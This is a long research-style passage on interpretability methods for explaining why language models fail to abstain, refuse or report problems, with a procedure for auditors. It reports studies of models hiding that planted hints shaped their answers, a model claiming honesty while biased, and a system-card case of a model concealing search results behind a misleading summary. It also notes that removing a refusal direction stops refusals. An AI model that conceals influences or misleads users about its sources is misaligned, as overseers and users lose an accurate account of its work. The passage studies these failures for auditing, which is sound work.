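Evidence on how training affects abstention comes from Tülu 3, an open series of models with a saved version from each training stage. Training on example responses and then on people's preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, made abstention worse. This identifies the stage responsible in one series, but not the change inside the model that caused the decline.

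All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later training may have changed the pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 makes up significantly fewer answers, although OpenAI is describing its own product. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt that described when to abstain also helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

### Why training might favour a guess

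In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in terms of training why models answer when they should abstain. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their account of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, relies on comparing two tasks. One is producing valid statements, and the other is judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

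err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_c is the model's error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If a model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones, err_c is close to a half and most of the dates it produces will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

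This explains the pickleball answer better than it explains a failure to abstain. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it would predict text poorly. They attribute the failure of later training to make models abstain to the way benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

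Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses and gets 10% of them right. The first scores 60 and the second 64, although the second has made 36 false statements. Developers who select or train models by this score will prefer the second.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala proposes subtracting points for errors and giving zero for expressing uncertainty. With a three-point penalty per error, the guessing model's score falls to −44. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%.

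The argument identifies an incentive, but it doesn't measure how much that incentive contributed to any particular model's behaviour. The drop in Tülu's abstention after training on checkable tasks is consistent with the argument, but other parts of training may also discourage abstention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate responses often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and that training passes this preference on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a third explanation, a proof that no computable model can avoid false answers on every possible input. That proof may limit how accurate a model can be, but it doesn't explain why a model guesses when it could have abstained.

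### What triggered the answer and what shaped the circuit

Training helps to explain why the model has a circuit that a familiar name can trigger. But it can't by itself explain why the model answered about Karpathy and abstained about Batson, because the same trained model gave both replies. Karpathy's name was familiar to the model, and that triggered the answer.

A simple version of the scoring argument, in which training only rewards guessing, doesn't easily explain why Haiku's circuit makes it decline by default. Lindsey and colleagues describe making up answers as the natural behaviour of a text predictor, which later training reduces. That training evidently rewarded Haiku for abstaining at least some of the time, and its remaining failures may come more from an imprecise cue than from a reward for guessing.

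Penalising wrong answers would not necessarily stop a model from answering when it should abstain. Suppose a model can tell only whether a name is familiar, and it knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions about familiar names. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, answering all 100 earns 80 − 60 = 20 points, while abstaining on all of them earns nothing. The model would still do best by answering every question, including the 20 it gets wrong. It could score higher with a cue that better separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, but only if training could find one.

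Base models can already represent distinctions relevant to abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues found their "known" and "unknown" features using a dictionary trained on the base model, and the features still affected whether the chat model abstained. Chat training seems to have connected a distinction the model had already learned to a new behaviour. Du and Hu found that six base models already separated impossible problems from answerable ones, with an average AUROC of about 0.98. The impossibility direction was nearly unrelated to the harm direction in those models too, and instruction training made little difference to this. So later training probably never built a strong link between recognising an impossible problem and declining to answer it, rather than breaking one that already worked.

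## Problems the model did not flag

Suppose a model adds up a client's invoices and reports the total without mentioning that one invoice appears twice. Mentioning the duplicate, unlike refusing, would not have stopped the model from answering, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that a mechanism for blocking answers failed.

A flag can also appear anywhere in a reply, or in a log, so an auditor can't use the first token as a stand-in for it.

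### Four explanations

The model may not have noticed the duplicate. It may have noticed it without treating it as worth reporting, had no instruction or channel for reporting it, or withheld it. "Noticed" here means that the model's internal activity represented the problem in a form that later computation could use. "Withheld" means that something working against disclosure stopped a signal that would have led to a report. Neither word implies awareness or intent.

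| Explanation | What internal activity should show | What should produce a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | No signal for the duplicate | Pointing out the two rows, or adding the signal |
| Not worth reporting | A signal for the duplicate, but little sign that it matters | A much larger invoice |
| No instruction or channel | Signals for the duplicate and its importance | An instruction to report errors, or a place to do so |
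| Withheld | Signals for the duplicate and its importance, and one against disclosure | Removing the signal against disclosure |

The last column can mislead, because an instruction to report errors may also make the model look for them. A model that flags the duplicate when given the instruction may not have noticed it without the instruction. Putting the instruction after the file helps a little, since the model's activity on the file is then the same in both runs. But the model could still compare the rows for the first time when it reads the instruction.

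### Detecting harm and producing it

A model that writes something harmful without a warning may still be able to tell that the text is harmful. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that support harmful responses but matter little for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful responses in three models. The models kept most general abilities but became worse at following instructions. Removing random weights of similar size did not sharply reduce harmful responses.

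The researchers then compared four abilities: producing harmful responses, refusing harmful requests, explaining what makes a request harmful, and telling harmful requests from benign ones. Removing the weights for producing harmful responses left the other three abilities largely intact, and damaging refusal likewise spared production. The weights behind the four abilities barely overlapped. The reply-inversion experiment had already suggested that judging harm is separate from declining requests, and these results show that a model can also lose the ability to produce harmful responses and still recognise harm.

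The separation is imperfect. After the removal, models began to refuse even when asked only to explain or detect harm, and the researchers had to bypass those refusals to show that the models could still do both. The researchers claim that the removed weights are necessary for harmful responses, but not that these weights are the whole mechanism. The separation was much clearer in safety-trained models than in their base versions.

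A missing warning is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect harm. But none of the four abilities includes raising a problem unasked. Orgad and colleagues measured detection and explanation by asking for them, and a model that can explain a danger on request may still not mention it otherwise.

### Hints that models follow without saying so

Experiments with planted hints are useful here because the experimenter knows what the model left out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Across models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that cited a professor's opinion and 35.5% for hints that cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Earlier tests that Young cites had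 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All such rates depend on the labelling method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A companion paper separates the reasoning from the answer that the user sees. In 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint:

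| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained such words 93% of the time, and none of its 819 answers did.

If the reasoning discusses the hint, a failure to notice it can't explain why the answer leaves it out. Withholding isn't necessarily the best explanation either, because an answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out plenty of harmless material too. A useful control would measure how often answers omit harmless considerations that were just as prominent in the reasoning.

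Another problem is that the word search counts "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for other reasons in thousands of tokens of reasoning. The paper also counts a model as having followed a hint whenever its wrong answer matched the hinted one, so some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes.

### Telling the model to report, or asking it afterwards

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that eleven models mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of runs under an ordinary prompt, and in 21.8% when the prompt warned that someone was monitoring their reasoning. When the prompt told them to look for hints and report them, the figure rose to 100%. At first sight, this supports the third explanation, that the models had lacked an instruction.

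However, with the same instruction and no hint in the question, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting a hint. This may be partly because the detector accepted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", so "I notice no hints" would apparently count. The 20.7% is also hard to interpret because it includes runs in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to disclose.

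Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of replies. He concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint when asked, even if it had not noticed it before.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a passage into the models' reasoning that gave a reason to leave out the most obvious name. They then asked why the name was missing. The models disclosed the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies when it was blatant, such as hatred of humans, and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it was plausible. Most of the other replies gave unrelated explanations.

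A lack of instruction can't explain these omissions, because the user asked directly. The disclosure rates may be too low, since they appear to include responses that did name the person. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected name 43.6% of the time when the reason was plausible. If none of those replies counted as disclosures, its disclosure rate among lists that omitted the name would be about 63%, not 35.3%. With blatant reasons, the same correction only raises its rate from about 5% to 7%. Hao and colleagues also report strong activity along directions related to deception while the models gave their unrelated explanations. This fits withholding but doesn't show that those directions caused it.

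### When the model denies the influence

Many recent models ignore planted hints, which makes tests that use them less informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for influence from a model's own values. In one task, the user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. In some prompts, an estimate above a threshold sends a donation to a good cause, and in others an estimate below it does. Most of the models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold sent money to the good cause.

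In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate starts at 54 million and falls to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary also describes the bet as an attempt at manipulation and states that the estimate is honest. Qwen models, by contrast, often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good side.

Claude had plainly noticed the bet, but it may not have noticed the bet's effect on its estimate. Betley and colleagues could measure the bias only by comparing many runs with different prompts, and a model has access only to its current run. If nothing in Claude's internal activity represented the estimate as biased, it had nothing to withhold, and it was mistaken about itself when it claimed to be honest.

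A model is more likely to mention an influence if it has to work with that influence in writing. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), all 11 models sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, but this was rare with complex hints, except in one Qwen model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 15 open-weight models were less likely to acknowledge a user's preference when it was only implicit or came from a tool's output. The models could usually identify the implicit preference in a separate task, but this doesn't establish that they noticed it while writing the original answer.

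### Looking inside for what the model noticed

A model's internal activity can help show whether it doesn't know something or knows it but doesn't say it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a forensic method in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. The test gives a model a question with candidate answers and uses the model's activity to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the test's balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, where guessing gives 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell when researchers had removed the knowledge. An auditor could try something similar with the invoices, but a new question would again test what the model can recognise, not what it noticed while adding up the total.

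Even a signal from the original run may not influence what the model reports. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that saw only the text. In 65% of the incorrect cases, the probe indicated an error while the model stated high confidence. Subtracting the error direction improved accuracy by at most 4%, and the paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. That experiment tested whether the signal could be used to fix the reasoning. To explain a missing flag, it would be more relevant to test whether strengthening the signal makes the model report a problem.

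A signal can also reach the output but be too weak to change the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were flawed, and it answered "yes" to all of them. Yet its logit for "yes" generally exceeded its logit for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid than when it was flawed. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The output therefore contained a signal for many of the flaws, but a constant bias towards "yes" outweighed it. This outcompeted signal fits none of the four explanations neatly, although a high bar for reporting comes closest.

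### A case from a system card

Developers publish system cards to document how they tested a model. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which an early version of the model searched for news about interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. An automated auditor supplied invented results in which Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. According to the system prompt, the user would not see the search results. The model did not mention the shutdown or the scandal, and wrote an upbeat summary from what it already knew, as though the search had supported it.

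Anthropic examined the model's activity with a dictionary of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injections, which are instructions or claims planted in material to manipulate a model, was active on the fake results. Before the reply, a feature for ignoring prompt injections and one that Anthropic labels "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. A "fake explanations" feature was active as the reply continued.

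When the researchers had the model write an analysis of the conversation from outside the assistant's role, it often identified the results as fabricated. This is good evidence that the model had not failed to notice the problem. Twelve of 30 such analyses also included the concern that the assistant's silence could be uncooperative or deceptive. Anthropic thinks the likely cause is training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs. It found the same pattern in other training transcripts, including one where the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

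Choosing between "not worth reporting" and "withheld" is harder. A model that believes the results are fake has a fair reason not to report them as news, but that doesn't justify implying that the search found something else. The "holding back" feature suggests withholding, but its label may be wrong, and its activity alone doesn't show that it kept anything out of the reply. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because in its tests on Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour over those made from the transcript alone.

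Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does use an intervention to study disclosure. In one evaluation, a developer's system prompt asks the model to mislead users subtly. When the researchers inhibited some features related to being tested, the model more often failed to tell users about that prompt. This may mean that a sense of being tested normally encourages disclosure, but inhibiting random features sometimes changed the scores just as much.

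### How far the inhibitor account reaches

The withholding explanation fits the inhibitor account best. If the feature for ignoring prompt injections kept the search results out of Claude's reply, it inhibited a report Claude would otherwise have made, and suppressing the feature should bring the report back.

If the model never detected the problem, it lacked an excitatory signal that would have made it more likely to flag the problem. A harm signal also inhibits the answer, but a signal for the duplicate invoice need not make the model less likely to report the total. At most, it would have made the model less likely to end its reply at that point.

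Each of the other two explanations can involve either a missing cause or active suppression. A small error may go unmentioned because nothing marked it as important or, as in the earlier spreadsheet example, because the instructions asked for a short reply. Similarly, the model may not flag an error because no instruction asked it to report errors, or because an instruction to reply with a single number prevented it. For the duplicate invoice, the auditor should therefore first check whether any signal for it formed, since looking for what suppressed the signal makes sense only if there was one.

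## Testing an explanation of a non-occurrence

The explanation "the model answered because no harm signal formed" implies that the model would have refused if the signal had formed. An auditor can test this by changing the model's internal activity and running it again, but some changes make the model refuse whether or not the explanation is true.

### What each intervention repairs

In the toy model of refusal, the chance of refusing is sigmoid(r − c), where r = −1 + 2 × max(0, h − s). A working refusal has a harm signal h of 3, no suppressor s and a pull to comply c of 2. In each of the three failures, the chance of refusing is 5%. The table shows the strength of the harm signal in each failure, and the chance of refusing after four interventions:

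| State | h before | Add 3 to h | Set h to 3 | Remove s | Lower c to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Suppressed signal | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Outcompeted signal | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Adding 3 to the harm signal produces a refusal in every state. If a suppressor is present, h rises to 6, the suppressor subtracts 3, and the usual 3 remains. If the pull to comply is 8, r rises from 5 to 11 and exceeds it. So an auditor who adds a harm signal and gets a refusal has not shown that the signal was missing.

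Patching sets h to 3 instead of adding to it, which is more informative because it changes nothing where h was already 3. Patching r to 5, its value in a working refusal, would not distinguish a missing signal from a suppressed one. It would repair both, because r comes after the point where the suppressor acts.

In the earlier example of a mixed failure, with a weak suppressor and a moderately strong pull to comply, correcting either one only partly restores the chance of refusing. If two repairs each partly work, the failure probably has two causes.

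### A procedure

For a real model, the auditor has to find the signals before changing them:

1. State which behaviour did not occur, in what stretch of the response, and how often.
2. Choose a comparison run in which the behaviour does occur and which otherwise differs as little as possible.
3. Read the candidate signals in both runs.
4. If a signal is weaker in the failed run, copy its activity from the comparison run and sample new responses.
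5. If a signal is equally strong in both runs, look for something that reduces or outweighs its effect. Remove the suspected suppressor, or weaken the rival tendency, and sample again.
6. Repeat the successful interventions with random directions of the same size, and on harmless requests.

The auditor can also patch in the other direction, copying the weak signal from the failed run into the comparison run to see whether the refusal disappears. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call restoring a signal "denoising" and removing it "noising". Denoising tests whether the signal is enough to bring the behaviour back, and noising tests whether the behaviour needed it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

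Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. In one example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activity from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, and copying from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark. Neither comparison would reveal components that do the same thing in both runs.

If the prompts differ in several ways, further comparisons can narrow down the cause. The multiple-choice questions that Epifantsev and colleagues used listed four options and told the model to reply with a single letter, while the open questions did neither. The researchers therefore also tested prompts with the options but without that instruction. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that the first token began a refusal was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it.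 Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results. Comparing only the original two formats could have led someone to attribute the lack of refusals to the options.

### Restoring a signal at its natural strength

Patching keeps each copied value within its normal range, but the combination may still be one the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a circle. Suppose a model's natural states are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention also push the activity of real networks away from its natural range.

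This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use, and the refusal would then return for reasons unrelated to why it was absent.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out whether researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The tasks were matching verbs to subjects and choosing "he" or "she", so the results may not carry over to refusal.

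Unusually large distances between patched and natural activity did not help identify interventions that worked through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for picking out successes that relied on a planted pathway, which is worse than guessing.

Liu and Chen's own test restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. Suppose a patch raises the log-odds of refusing from −3 to 3. If the restriction lowers them only to 2.5, ordinary activity accounts for most of the refusal. If it lowers them to −2, the refusal depended on activity that ordinary refusals don't involve. The test worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00), but it was unreliable in the three larger models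 when only the combination of their values was unusual (0.39 to 0.70).

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task when the researchers excluded the most likely locations of the real signal and then searched for an effective direction. Searches also tended to find the planted pathways. Auditors should therefore be more cautious about a direction optimised to produce refusals than about activity copied from a comparison run.

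### Ruling out a general push towards refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Making a model refuse by adding the direction is therefore weak evidence that it originally answered because a harm signal was missing. The same change makes a model refuse a question about yoga, where there was no harm to signal.

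Later work has revised the claim that there is only one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted 11 directions in each of three models from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. In one of the models, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost unrelated.

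Adding these directions had nearly the same effect on whether the models refused. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 90% of both the harmful prompts and the harmless ones. The directions mainly changed how the models refused. For example, a direction drawn from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model is not human. Another, drawn from incomplete requests, produced short expressions of confusion.

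The directions differed more in their effects when they were removed. Removing a direction drawn from one kind of refusal eliminated 0% to 73.5% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model and the direction, while removing one drawn from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 69.5% to 87.1%. The paper concludes that different kinds of refusal share a core but also have parts of their own.

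If an auditor adds a refusal-related direction and the model refuses, the refusal is only weak evidence of which signal was absent. Its wording is a clue, but the stated reason may be wrong, as it was when Claude refused the disguised question about detecting a weapon.

Random directions are a useful control because they show whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal than the features the researchers had selected. But one selected feature, for scams, would pass this control even though it made the model refuse a harmless question that it had been right to answer, about how to get a client to pay for a service.

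As a second control, an auditor can therefore copy activity between two harmless requests that differ in the same way as the failed request and its comparison. If this also produces refusals, the patch carries something other than harm, perhaps a response to blunt wording. A refusal after copying the supposed harm signal into a question about pasta would not count against the explanation, because a real harm signal should cause a refusal there too.

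When the intervention removes a component suspected of suppressing refusal, harmless requests are a good control because they should contain no harm signal for it to suppress. If the model starts refusing requests for pasta recipes after the component is removed, the component was probably supporting answers in general.

A patch that damages the model can also look as if it restored the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only disrupts a model tends to make its predictions more even. In a failed run, "Here" has a much higher logit than "I", so disruption would narrow the gap and seem to favour refusing. The auditor should check each logit separately and read some of the responses.

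### When two links are missing

Restoring one signal may do nothing because a second one is also missing. In Claude's late refusal, the harmful-request features seemed to need both the weapon and the request to make it. The toy model can represent such a case if r = −1 + 2 × min(h, g), where h is now a signal that the object is dangerous and g a signal that the user wants to make it. With c at 2, the chance of refusing is:

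| | g = 0 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| h = 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If a model refuses only when two signals are both present, and both are 0 in the run without a refusal, an auditor who restores one at a time will reject both, although their joint absence explains why the model did not refuse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this structure an AND gate and recommends starting from the run in which the behaviour occurs. Removing either signal from that run has a large effect, so the auditor finds both and can then restore them together in the run without a refusal.

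The opposite structure is an OR gate, in which either signal is enough. Restoring one then brings the refusal back, but removing one from the comparison run has no effect because the other is still there. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this contrast to classify the links in a network:

| Type of link | Does restoring it alone have an effect? | Does removing it alone have an effect? |
|---|---|---|
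| AND | No | Yes |
| OR | Yes | No |
| Additive | Yes | Yes |

An auditor who looks only at how often the model refuses can easily get this classification wrong. Suppose the log-odds of refusing start at −9 and each of two signals adds 6. The chance of refusing is about 0.01% with neither signal, 5% with one and 95% with both. In 50 responses in each case, the auditor might see no refusals, then two, then 48, and conclude that the signals form an AND gate. But the log-odds are −9, −3 and 3, so the two signals contribute equally and independently.

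Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences between logits for this reason. The same measure clarifies the multiple-choice experiment, where the probability of a refusing token reached only 0.05 after the researchers removed some attention heads. In log-odds, this is a rise from about −5 to −3, two-fifths of the way to 0, where a refusing first token would be as likely as not. Removing the heads had a substantial effect, even though the model still rarely began a refusal.

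Removal tests are harder to interpret when components form an OR gate, meaning that any one of them can produce the outcome. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that adding any one of these components may change a decision even if removing any one of them does not. A spare component may also be inactive until another is removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found redundant refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

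Suppressors can be redundant too. If two suppressors can each cancel the harm signal, removing only one will not bring the refusal back, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that nothing suppressed the signal. Removing candidates in pairs would solve this, but 20 candidates make 190 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that the comparison runs give some reason to suspect.

### Signals that can be read but are not used

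A probe can find a signal in a model's activity that does not affect the model's response. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes y = 1 × x₁ + 0 × x₂. If x₂ is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, a probe on x₂ will identify harmful requests perfectly, even though changing x₂ does not change y.

Changes to a layer's input that leave its output the same lie in the layer's null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the later layers together and define it for a particular set of inputs. A signal that doesn't affect the model's responses to the requests an auditor tested may therefore still affect its responses to others.

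A signal that the model doesn't use can mislead the auditor. If the signal is present in the failed run, the auditor may look for a suppressor that doesn't exist. If it is present only in the comparison run, it will look like the signal whose absence caused the failure.

Restoring the signal in one run and removing it from the other usually shows whether the model uses it. The effect should appear on removal if the signal feeds a simple AND gate and on restoration if it feeds a simple OR gate. If neither intervention has an effect, the model probably doesn't use the signal in these runs, though it may use related activity in a different direction from the one the probe found.

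### A worked example

Suppose a phone company wants its assistant to refuse to help people spy on others. A user asks how to keep an eye on his wife's phone without her noticing, and the assistant tells him. The auditor creates a comparison request by replacing "keep an eye on" with "spy on". At the end of the request, a candidate harm signal has an average strength of 0.4 in the original and 2.9 in the comparison. The auditor then samples 50 responses in each of seven conditions. All the numbers here are invented.

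| Condition | Refusals in 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 3 | 2% to 16% |
| Comparison request | 46 | 81% to 97% |
| Original, with the harm signal copied from the comparison | 41 | 69% to 90% |
| Comparison, with the harm signal copied from the original | 9 | 10% to 31% |
| Original, with random directions of the same size | 4 | 3% to 19% |
| Original, with a suspected suppressor removed | 5 | 4% to 21% |
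| Harmless pair, with the signal copied in the same way | 2 | 1% to 13% |

For the random control, the auditor uses a new direction for each of the 50 responses, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual direction. In the harmless pair of prompts, the user asks how to "keep an eye on" garden birds in one and how to "spy on" them in the other.

The intervals show which underlying refusal rates are reasonably compatible with each count. They come from the Wilson formula:

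(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of refusals, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The refusal rate was 74 percentage points higher with the harm signal restored than with random directions, with an interval of about 57 to 84 points. The auditor can be confident that the signal matters, but it is less clear whether it accounts for the whole difference between the two requests. The restored run's refusal rate was 10 points below the comparison's, with an interval from 24 points below to 4 points above.

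Even an exact match would not prove that the auditor had found everything. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that models also contain components that work against a behaviour. A patch that restores only some helpful components and no opposing ones can look like a complete repair.

Removing the suspected suppressor raised the refusal rate by only 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 16. This result does not support the suppression explanation, but 50 responses are too few to rule out a weak suppressor.

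The intervals account only for chance in sampling the responses, not for errors in labelling refusals, and they apply only to this one request. To make a claim about euphemisms for spying in general, the auditor would need many such pairs. Collecting one response to each of 50 requests would be more useful than collecting 50 responses to the same request.

The auditor still has to explain why the harm signal was weak. This takes the same method applied one step earlier, measuring the strength of the harm signal instead of the refusal rate. Suppose a feature for covert surveillance is active in an early layer in the comparison run but not in the original, and copying its activation into the original run raises the harm signal from 0.4 to 2.5. The signal was then weak mainly because "keep an eye on" did not activate that feature.

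### How to state the answer

A well-supported answer reports the evidence along with the cause, and includes the tests that nobody ran. For the phone example, it would look like this:

| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | No refusal anywhere in the response, in 47 of 50 responses |
| Comparison | The same request with "spy on", which the model refused in 46 of 50 responses |
| Absent signal | A harm signal at the end of the request, at 0.4 instead of 2.9 |
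| Its cause | "Keep an eye on" did not activate an earlier feature for covert surveillance |
| Tests passed | Restoring the signal brought refusals back and removing it from the comparison run reduced them; random directions and the harmless pair produced few refusals |
| Tests not run | Removing suppressors in pairs; restricting later neurons to their usual range; other requests of the same kind |

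An auditor who can use a model only through its chat window could fill in the first two rows. They could then say that the assistant failed to refuse because the user wrote "keep an eye on" rather than "spy on". This is useful and may be enough to prompt a repair, but any claim about what was missing inside the model would be a guess.
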